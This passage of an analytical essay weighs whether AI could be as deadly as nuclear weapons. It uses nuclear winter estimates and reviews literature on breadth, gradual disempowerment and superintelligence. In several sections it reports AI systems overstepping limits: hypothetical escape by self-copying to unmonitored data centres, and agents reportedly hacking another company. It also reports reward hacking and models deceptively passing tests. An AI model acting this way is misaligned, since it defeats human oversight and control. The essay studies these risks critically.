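The famine study started with soot already in the upper atmosphere, using earlier estimates of how much a war would produce, rather than simulating burning cities. Other climate modellers have mostly done the same. In 2026, researchers used a British climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia (University of Exeter, *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*). They also assumed 5 million tonnes of soot. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the simulated northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and that the disturbance lasted about six years. Agreement between different climate models is good evidence of what 5 million tonnes of soot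 would do, but it is no evidence that a war would put that much into the upper atmosphere.

Researchers estimate the soot by multiplying the fuel in the target areas by the share that burns, the share of burnt material that becomes soot, and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Errors in these four numbers multiply too. If each true value were half of what a modeller assumed, the soot would be a sixteenth of the estimate, and 150 million tonnes would become about 9 million. That is less soot than in the second row of the table, and the famine might threaten hundreds of millions of people instead of 5 billion.

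Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth severely, but disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect a lot, while those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, generally expect much less. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons shapes their conclusions, and scientists at the laboratories suspect their opponents of political motives.

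The physical evidence is mixed. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as the sun warmed it, and stayed there for months. This supports the idea that soot can lift itself, but those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. Nagasaki did not have a firestorm on the scale of Hiroshima's, and a modern city of concrete may burn differently from a Japanese city of wooden houses.

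An informal estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, used an average of 0.7 million tonnes of soot for 100 explosions, a seventh of the amount in the famine study. A commenter objected that this gave too much weight to the Los Alamos model, which fails to reproduce the Hiroshima firestorm even when the simulated city contains plenty of fuel. This is a serious objection to the model, but one firestorm in 1945 can't establish how often modern cities would produce firestorms.

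The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own and gave no death toll for any scenario. It found that uncertainty is greatest at the two ends of the chain, in how cities burn and how people respond, and grows with every step in between. It recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming. At the study's launch, the National Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

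Robock and colleagues take the review to mean that the open question is how severe the effects would be, not whether they could be severe. That is fair, but a comparison with AI requires knowing how severe they would be. The review also excluded fallout, an omission that its co-author Susan Solomon discussed as a major limitation in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A United Nations panel is studying fallout along with climate and food, and is due to publish its results in 2027.

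Direct deaths are easier to estimate. In the announcement of his lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon calls deaths from blast, burns and immediate radiation relatively easy to compute and puts them in the hundreds of millions. He says environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people, but considers those deaths hard to predict. Toon also co-wrote the famine study, so his agreement with it adds little evidence. Even without nuclear winter, an all-out war aimed at cities could kill several times as many people as the Second World War.

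### Speed, recovery and the choice of benchmark

The table below gives the size, route, speed and reversibility of the harm for each benchmark. The famine figures are upper estimates that depend on disputed soot projections. All the figures assume that the war happens and don't account for how likely it is.

| | One city | Regional war | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 100,000 deaths, possibly over a million | 27 to 127 million direct deaths, and up to 2 billion from famine | About 360 million direct deaths, and 5 billion or more from famine |
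| Route | Blast, fire and radiation | The same, then climate and food | The same, then climate and food |
| Speed | Minutes to months | Days for the attacks, a year or two for famine | Hours or days for the attacks, a year or two for famine |
| Reversibility | People can rebuild the city within decades | The climate recovers in roughly six to ten years | The cooling lasts more than ten years, and longer in the oceans |

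Hiroshima has more than a million inhabitants today. It could recover because the rest of Japan, and later other countries, had people, food and materials to spare. After an all-out war, few places would have anything to spare, and nobody has a way to remove soot from the stratosphere. Famine would arrive slowly, so governments would have some time to ration food and plant different crops, but they would have no such time to respond to the missiles.

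Some damage would outlast the cooling, because soot also destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a regional war with 5 million tonnes of soot would cause between 5,300 and 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. That would ordinarily count as a major disaster, but the famine would kill far more people.

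The three benchmarks differ so much that "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one they mean. Five billion deaths is 50,000 times as many as 100,000. An AI failure that killed 200,000 people would have a higher death toll than most estimates for Hiroshima, but less than 1 percent of the direct deaths in the smallest regional war in the famine study.

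## The case that breadth makes AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon can destroy a city by itself. People who argue from breadth think AI could do comparable harm because of where people install it and how much they let it decide there. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are putting AI into most of the activities on which they depend, such as power, food, medicine, finance and defence.
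2. Competition pushes companies and governments to let AI systems act without approval, where the systems once only gave advice.
3. Many of these systems share models and suppliers.
4. One failure, attack or misaligned aim (an aim that differs from what people wanted the system to pursue) could therefore reach many vital systems at once.
5. Losing many vital systems at once could kill as many people as nuclear weapons.

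The claims about the spread of AI and about shared suppliers are empirical, and anyone with access to enough companies' contracts could check them today. The claim about competition is also empirical, but it is mostly a forecast of what companies and governments will do. The claim that one failure could reach many systems is an inference, and it fails wherever something stops the fault from spreading. A hospital and a power station might run the same model, but if engineers at the power station can switch to manual operation, a fault in the model need not cause a blackout. Advocates often leave the premise about deaths unstated, although the comparison with nuclear weapons depends on it.

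### How advice becomes control

Suppose a hospital's software suggests drug doses for a doctor to approve. If a rival hospital lets its software send orders straight to the pharmacy and treats patients faster, the first hospital's managers have a reason to do the same. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen across the economy. They argue that AI systems will eventually make faster and better decisions about investments and supplies, so companies that insist on close human supervision will lose business to companies that don't.

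*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a similar scenario involving armies. Officers begin by asking an AI system for the best plan. Its plans are better than theirs, and new weapons leave them less time to respond to an attack, so they let the system retaliate on its own. They would prefer every army to automate less, but they don't trust their enemies to hold back. Such officers could be acting rationally. In one example, with percentages chosen for illustration, leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

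A real example from civilian industry is Boeing, which was competing with Airbus when it added software meant to keep a new airliner stable. It tested the software too little and did not train pilots properly, and two crashes within months killed 346 people. Both aircraft had the same software, so this was also a small common-cause failure. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet. Evidently, competition can put a flawed automatic system in control, but people can take that control back, at least when the system is easy to do without.

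AI systems from different suppliers can also share weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers build new models on their most successful old ones, and that rivals imitate them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how flaws can also spread through training text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote so much about Sydney that it became part of the text on which companies train later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the case suggests that a bank that bought AI from two suppliers as a precaution could still find the same flaw in both.

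### A sudden loss of control

In the sudden version of the argument, people hand over control to AI for years without much trouble, and then the harm comes all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety write that AI is about to become a technology with "destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons". In one of their scenarios, people gradually give more control to groups of AI systems, which start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. By then the systems may be running power grids or the internet. Few people would accept less reliable services in order to switch the systems off, and the workers who once ran those services by hand may have forgotten how to do it.

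The paper argues that a system would turn against people partly because developers, who can seldom specify exactly what they want, give it a measurable goal instead. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which it earned points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled, hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored more than it could have by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect more intelligent systems to be better at finding such loopholes. They also expect competition to favour systems with fewer ethical constraints, since a system that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

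The boat is good evidence that a system can pursue the wrong aim, but much weaker evidence that a system running a power grid would pursue an aim that killed people. The paper relies on reasoning about future systems for that second claim. Its use of the word "selfish" can also mislead, because it covers any trait that expands the influence of AI at people's expense, even if the system merely replaces some workers and has no concept of a human. Selfish AI already exists by that definition, but this does not imply hostile AI. The paper also acknowledges that the systems of 2023 were not advanced enough to contribute to every risk it discusses.

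Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI, unlike specialised tools, spans virtually every sector, which makes its risks wide-ranging and hard to predict. Many people therefore compare it to electricity, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology because the electricity comparison does not convey the danger to national security. This explains their choice of analogy but does not establish how much harm AI could do.

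Their most relevant example is a cyberweapon that uses AI to destroy a state's critical infrastructure suddenly and completely. They call such a weapon "subnuclear", meaning that its owner could subdue rivals without removing their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a cyberweapon needs targets that run on computers, and it matters little whether those computers use AI. In 2015, Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, and the attack did not depend on the grid using AI. So part of the danger that people attribute to the breadth of AI comes from the breadth of computing, which is older. AI would add to that danger by making attackers more capable, or by replacing the staff who could restore power.

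### Institutions that no longer need people

The gradual version requires no attack. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. First, people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which protects people even under governments that ignore their votes. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

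In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of it for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, so they would have less to spend and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Governments could also become less responsive to their citizens. Some governments with large oil revenues have less need to listen to citizens because they depend little on their taxes, and the same might become true of a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies. Automated forces might also obey an order to shoot at a crowd that human soldiers and police officers could refuse.

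Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They object to other remedies on similar grounds, because a state strong enough to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would also have more power over what people read and say. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

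The number of deaths would depend on how far disempowerment goes. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people could be richer than they are today but have almost no say in how the economy develops. Under absolute disempowerment, they could not meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers would stop making goods for customers with no money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents much the same path in a flowchart, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. The flowchart is based on an earlier scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it makes the argument easier to follow but adds no evidence for it.

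Only absolute disempowerment could match the death toll of a nuclear war, and Kulveit and colleagues give neither a number of deaths nor a date. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, so their use of the term does not imply any particular number of deaths. Their argument also relies on different premises from the sudden version. It assumes that AI spreads and takes over decisions, but not that the systems share a model or fail together. The outcome could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

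That makes the forecast hard to test. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Rising wages over the next decade would therefore fit both this forecast and the most optimistic one. A better test would be whether people keep their influence over large decisions. The paper proposes measures of this, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

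### Disruptions that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a cumulative version of the risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers on the subject instead imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing power.

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect each other, to explain how small faults could grow. A bug in one model can cause failures in systems that rely on it, and corrupted data can spread through the process that companies use to train several models. If one AI system's mistaken output becomes another's input, the error may grow as it passes along. Most such faults fade, but once a system is near a threshold, even a small one can change how the whole system behaves. She compares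 the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases and to a nuclear arms race, in which each addition raises the danger a little, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

Kasirzadeh also answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports both sides, because the pandemic killed millions but power and food supplies kept working in most countries. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. She sees this complexity as an advantage, because it gives researchers a reason to look for interactions and early warning signs. But she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later research, so her account can't show whether society is close to one.

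In their CISAC essay on nuclear winter, which also appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that comparing AI to a nuclear attack reflects an outdated early Cold War view and ignores what people have since learned about nuclear danger. They think a slower, spreading disruption is beginning with AI-powered disinformation, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and fake media that make it harder for people to agree on what is real.

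Their comparison describes well how harm could spread, but it is little help in estimating how much harm there would be. In a nuclear winter, every step from soot to failed harvests is physical, and scientists can put numbers on each, even though they disagree about the soot. Nobody has worked out a comparable chain from polarisation to mass death. The analogy can also suggest a death toll in the billions, although the two cases are alike only in how one failure leads to another.

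In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without real opposition. He says they include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, protests, new laws and refusal to use the technology, all of which have changed the course of earlier inventions. Slow adoption would have a similar effect.

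Jedlička overstates this a little. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But neither shows that the opposition would lose, and some already exists, such as Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence. Jedlička still sees cause for concern, because he thinks the fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, perhaps before such AI exists.

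### The argument that does not need breadth

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, reach a more alarming conclusion by a different argument. They hold that a sufficiently capable AI system could obtain access that nobody gave it. In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list ten ways in which nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligence would be:

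- Nuclear weapons are no smarter than people.
- They cannot copy themselves.
- They cannot improve themselves.
- They make no plans, so a country that builds one does not have to worry that it will refuse to be owned.
- Scientists understand them well enough to calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before building it.
- Each one is hard to make, whereas a developer could run 100,000 copies of an AI system within a week of making the first.
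- A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.
- No private companies are increasing the world's nuclear stockpile tenfold every year.
- Nearly everyone agrees that nuclear explosions kill people, while AI experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all.
- World leaders treat nuclear war as a real possibility and work to prevent it.

They add that people would get only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely, whereas engineers can study a reactor that has exploded and do better next time. They do say that AI could be easier to manage than a reactor in one way, because people who fully understood AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they think nobody is close to that level of understanding.

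The danger comes from what the system can do, and none of the ten differences concerns how many activities people use AI for. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that any plan powerful enough to achieve something very hard is dangerous, whether or not the system behind it is self-aware. It also argues that AI might overtake human scientists with just one of its many possible advantages, such as speed or skill at mathematics. AI would stay at human level while people adapted only if several things went right together.

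The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests how a system with no official role could gain power. It could steal money through cyberattacks, copy itself to poorly monitored data centres and pay people to do physical work. It could also offer advanced weapons to countries that wanted to catch up with their rivals. Unauthorised access has already happened, though on a scale very far from taking over a country. In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, the journalist Jagannathan (2026) mentions the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models.

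If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, limiting deployment would not limit the danger. A government could ban AI from every hospital, bank and power station, and a superintelligence in a single laboratory could still kill everyone. The only effective safeguard would be to limit how capable developers make their systems. AI would then be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but not because of its breadth. If they are wrong, and even very capable systems could do little without access that people gave them, keeping AI out of vital systems would be a good defence.

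Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a struggle between people and a hostile superintelligence might be long, because accumulating power takes time. A system that already ran factories and power grids would need less time, so breadth would make the danger worse even if it did not create it.

The list of differences is better evidence that a superintelligence would be hard to control than that it would kill people. Some of the differences are attitudes, which could change after a frightening accident. The claim that there is only one attempt assumes that the first failure would kill everyone. Most importantly, the argument is about systems that do not exist, and we cannot settle how much a far more intelligent system could achieve by intelligence alone by observing today's systems.

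### From a list of uses to mass death

The main objection to the argument from breadth is that listing many uses of AI does not explain how it would kill people. Jagannathan says that unchecked AI could do more damage than nuclear weapons, in civilian life as well as in war. His examples include lost jobs, online scams, automated crime and a stock market crash. These are real harms, but adding more like them would not explain how AI could kill even one city's population.

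Kasirzadeh imagines one route to catastrophe in a scenario set in 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets crash, and years of AI-made disinformation help turn protests into riots. Faults in AI systems spread to health care and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She gives no death toll and does not discuss how the blackout would affect water and food supplies, though shortages of these would presumably cause many of the deaths.

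The table below fills in those steps for a failure shared by systems that control electric power. It covers loss of control through either a fault or an attack, because both would have the same effect on people left without electricity.

| Step | Reason to expect it | How much is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems run the power grids of many countries without approval | Operators want to save money and respond faster | It is a forecast |
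| A shared flaw or an attack shuts the grids down together | Hackers cut off part of Ukraine's power in 2015 | The scale is conjecture, since that attack affected one country |
| The power stays off for weeks | An attack could wreck equipment, and staff may have lost the skill to work by hand | Almost entirely conjecture |
| Water pumps, refrigerators, fuel pumps and hospital equipment stop | They need electricity, and backup generators run out of fuel | Little, except for the timing |
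| People die from dirty water, hunger and lack of treatment | People cannot live long without these services | That some would die is nearly certain, but the number is conjecture |
| Little help arrives from abroad | Other countries have the same problem | Conjecture |

A rough calculation shows how deadly a blackout would have to be to match nuclear weapons. About 8 in every 1,000 people worldwide die in a normal year, so among a billion people roughly 22,000 die every day. If a blackout doubled the death rate among a billion people, it would cause 100,000 extra deaths, the benchmark for one destroyed city, within five days. To match the 27 million direct deaths in the smallest regional war in the famine study, their death rate would have to stay at ten times normal for about four and a half months. To match the 360 million direct deaths in the all-out war, the blackout would have to kill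 more than a third of the billion people affected.

A failure of this kind could plausibly do as much harm as a nuclear attack on one city if the power stayed off for more than a few days across a very large area. To reach the higher benchmarks, the power would have to stay off for months while governments failed to get water and food to people by other means. Unlike a nuclear attack, a software failure may leave the power station and its engineers unharmed.

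Breadth matters most when services need repair. To restart a power station, engineers need telephones, fuel, spare parts and a way to pay for them. They can get these from other sectors if only the grid has failed, but if the same fault has also stopped communications, transport and banking, each repair has to wait for another. A few more uses of AI in these sectors could greatly increase the danger, while a thousand more in advertising or entertainment would add almost nothing.

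## The case that breadth makes AI unlike a nuclear weapon

Most uses of AI are more like advertising than running a power grid, and some writers conclude that breadth makes AI less like a nuclear weapon. They often compare AI to electricity, which kills people through shocks and fires and powers machines that injure workers. Each danger has its own remedy, such as fuses, building codes or machine guards, and people don't usually add them up to compare electricity with a bomb. On this view, a bomb is built to destroy things, while a technology that people use for everything causes many kinds of harm, most of them local, that people can manage separately.

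In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University call AI a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". They expect most uses to be commercial, and many military uses to involve no weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. They argue that governments could update existing rules instead of inventing a new system, because national and international bodies already oversee almost every activity in which people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. They add that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position in the world, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

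The fact that AI isn't a weapon is little guide to how many people it could kill, since a dam isn't a weapon either and its failure can kill many people. The stronger part of the argument is that separate uses of AI tend to fail separately. If a bank's software misjudges a loan, no hospital gives the wrong dose as a result, so more uses would mean more accidents but not larger ones. That reasoning doesn't hold for a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many systems fail at once.

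The comparison with electricity is also incomplete because AI agents are harder to predict. Current follows known physical laws, so an engineer can work out in advance what a fuse has to stop. An AI agent chooses among actions that nobody has listed beforehand, as when OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Electricity itself can do large, widespread harm, as in a long blackout across a continent.

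### Slow adoption

The fullest version of the argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI over decades and can stay in control of it. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and how people use those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but most of the benefits and harms come from use, which depends on how fast organisations can change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired and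 trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 kinds of software that predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The medical software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that a doctor had already found.

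The sepsis tool is good evidence that such failures happen, but it complicates the case for caution because the problem came to light while hospitals were using the tool.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most careful adopters, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, hire technicians and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask a chatbot. The forecasters cite a study, now dated, in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without much involvement from their institutions. They also think that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The history of electric motors may be a poor guide to the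 speed of AI adoption, because electricity needed wires and new factories, whereas AI can arrive in an update to software that most workplaces already have.

This reply is stronger on breadth than on degree of control. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment still decides what to prescribe, so AI can spread through medicine quickly while its control over patients stays small. But if most doctors in a country consulted the same model, an error in it could lead many of them to the same mistake. And once the software is in place, letting it act without approval might take little more than changing its settings.

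The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Slow change is not necessarily safe. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, could take decades.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify the limits of their earlier argument from slow adoption. They write that it explains why jobs change slowly, but that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. The danger from attacks depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology. They are fairly hopeful, because software that finds security flaws far faster than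 any person has been freely available for years and is now mainly a tool for defenders. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the meantime, and recall that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet. Slow adoption therefore offers some protection against accidents with AI in vital services, but very little against people who use AI to attack them.

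### How much control to hand over

The argument that AI's breadth makes it dangerous depends on competition pushing people to let AI systems act without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a person approve every action often fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful rival gets ahead. But they think there are many options between approving everything and approving nothing. Operators can audit a system before and during use, give it access only to what its task requires, set limits at which it stops automatically, and make its actions reversible. In nuclear power stations, narrow automatic tools already handle tasks too fast for people, while people control the plant as a whole.

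Narayanan and Kapoor also see nothing new in companies cutting corners on safety to get ahead. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all did it, and they stopped once regulation made them bear the cost of the harm. Among developers of driverless cars, Waymo was the most careful and now has the best safety record. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless car unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results.

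Driverless cars are a favourable example, though, because it is clear after a crash whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast these cars with social media, where researchers still disagree about which harms recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. A failure that passed through five suppliers' systems before it killed anyone might be as hard to trace as the harms of social media.

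Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their argument, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a big omission in a comparison with nuclear weapons, because it leaves out the scenario by Hendrycks and colleagues in which officers let an AI system retaliate on its own. For civilian accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a comparison with nuclear power. A country with unsafe reactors mostly harms its own people, so countries never raced to build reactors as they raced to build bombs. But the comparison assumes that the harm from AI accidents also stays local, and it would not if a supplier sent a faulty update to customers in 50 countries.

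The forecasters at the AI Futures Project accept that audits, monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. They argue that these controls wouldn't be enough against a hostile superintelligence, so developers would need to make sure that it didn't have hostile aims. They illustrate this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become much more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are right, ordinary controls could work indefinitely, but we can't tell whether they are right by testing today's systems.

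### Trial and correction

People rarely foresee everything that can go wrong with a technology, so they use it and fix what fails. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. New rules followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the fear that an AI system told to make paper clips would use up everything people need to survive. They argue that a system would have to do well in smaller jobs long before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot told to get paper clips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

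Trial and correction works if people survive the first failure, notice it, understand its cause and have time to fix it. The Flash Crash met all these conditions. A system that behaved well only during tests would not meet them, because each test it passed would make people more confident in it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models. They consider it an engineering problem to be solved through testing and monitoring, and they point out that developers have the advantage of being able to examine the inside of a model. An ordinary bug could also escape every small trial if it appeared only under rare conditions, such as a surge in demand across a whole power grid.

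There may also be little time to make corrections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses". This is a forecast by someone who sells AI. Many corrections don't need Congress, since a company can fix its own software and a regulator can often change its own rules, but new rules for a whole industry often require legislation.

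*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, contrasts the small number of nuclear states with the many companies and countries that develop AI. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall the model from the thousands of computers that hold it. Removing its safeguards is also cheap and easy.

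A flaw in one AI model affects fewer people when many developers supply different models. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting AI to a few companies would recreate the problem of the 2000s, when worms spread through Microsoft Windows because so many computers had the same weaknesses. They accept that an AI agent controlling nearly every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, though they blame the concentration of power more than the AI. More suppliers would make a single huge failure less likely, but would also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw.

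### Regulating one use at a time

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is more like industrialisation than a nuclear weapon. He was writing after the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some commentators had argued that no government would let a private company with nuclear weapons dictate how they were used. Patel replies that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI has thousands of applications across the economy. He adds that industrialisation also led to aerial bombing, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, and that free societies restricted those products without taking control of every factory. He would therefore ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and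 restrict governments' use of it for surveillance.

This is a reasonable argument about who should control AI, but it doesn't show that AI would do less harm than nuclear weapons. If AI is like industrialisation, its worst effects could include new weapons as destructive as those industrialisation produced. The history of restricting those weapons is only partly reassuring. Armies used poison gas throughout the First World War before states banned its use in 1925, and the restrictions on nuclear weapons have left thousands in place.

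Harmful uses of AI are also hard to separate from harmless ones. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to the level a bomb needs, so inspectors know what to look for. AI has no such dividing line, because the same system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Patel's proposal partly addresses this, because it would ban attacks rather than software. But such a ban works by deterrence, so it would not prevent accidents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson that earlier technologies were in many ways simpler to deal with because specific industries built them for specific purposes, while AI "could become anything".

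Patel's own forecast weakens his comparison more than these objections do. He expects that within 20 years AI will make up 99 percent of the workforce in business, government and the armed forces, including soldiers and police. Factories, by contrast, changed what workers did but still needed them. He would also no longer accept private control if only one company could build robot armies and might use its lead to take over the world. He thinks this unlikely because he expects many companies to stay competitive.

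### Catastrophic for whom?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) say that dependence on AI in critical infrastructure could be a significant vulnerability but "would not be catastrophic for the species". They also wrote, in June 2023, that no hard scientific evidence yet pointed to an existential risk from AI, and that talk of such a risk distracted people from harms already affecting ethnic minorities and poorer countries.

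Afina and Lewis are probably right that infrastructure failures alone would not cause human extinction. Even in a terrible blackout, many people with their own wells, crops and fuel would survive. But the destruction of one city would not be catastrophic for the species either, nor would most regional nuclear wars. If a failure of AI-run infrastructure killed 30 million people, their statement would still be true, even though more people would have died than the bombs kill in the smallest war in the famine study.

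They also overstate the danger of nuclear weapons when they write that fewer than 100 could destroy the conditions for human habitation. The famine study's scenario with 100 weapons would be an immense disaster, but most of humanity would survive.

### Less harm, or a different remedy

All these writers reject the nuclear comparison in some form, but they don't all think that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

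| | How large the harm could be | Why nuclear-style controls are wrong for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Civilian catastrophes are possible but speculative, and inequality and loss of trust matter more | They would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure |
| Afina and Lewis | Serious, but with no hard evidence of a threat to the species | Software leaves no physical traces like those of uranium |
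| Horowitz and Kahn | Uncertain, including whether AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction | No ingredient of AI is as easy to restrict as uranium or plutonium |
| Patel | Potentially enormous | They would give governments too much power over the whole economy |
| Klyman and Piliero | Catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons, though AI has not yet caused mass deaths | Development is too widely spread, and developers can copy software freely |

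Only Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail that the harm is likely to be smaller. Afina and Lewis mostly assert it, and Horowitz and Kahn leave the question open. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, so citing them as sceptics about the danger is a misreading.

### Counting the benefits

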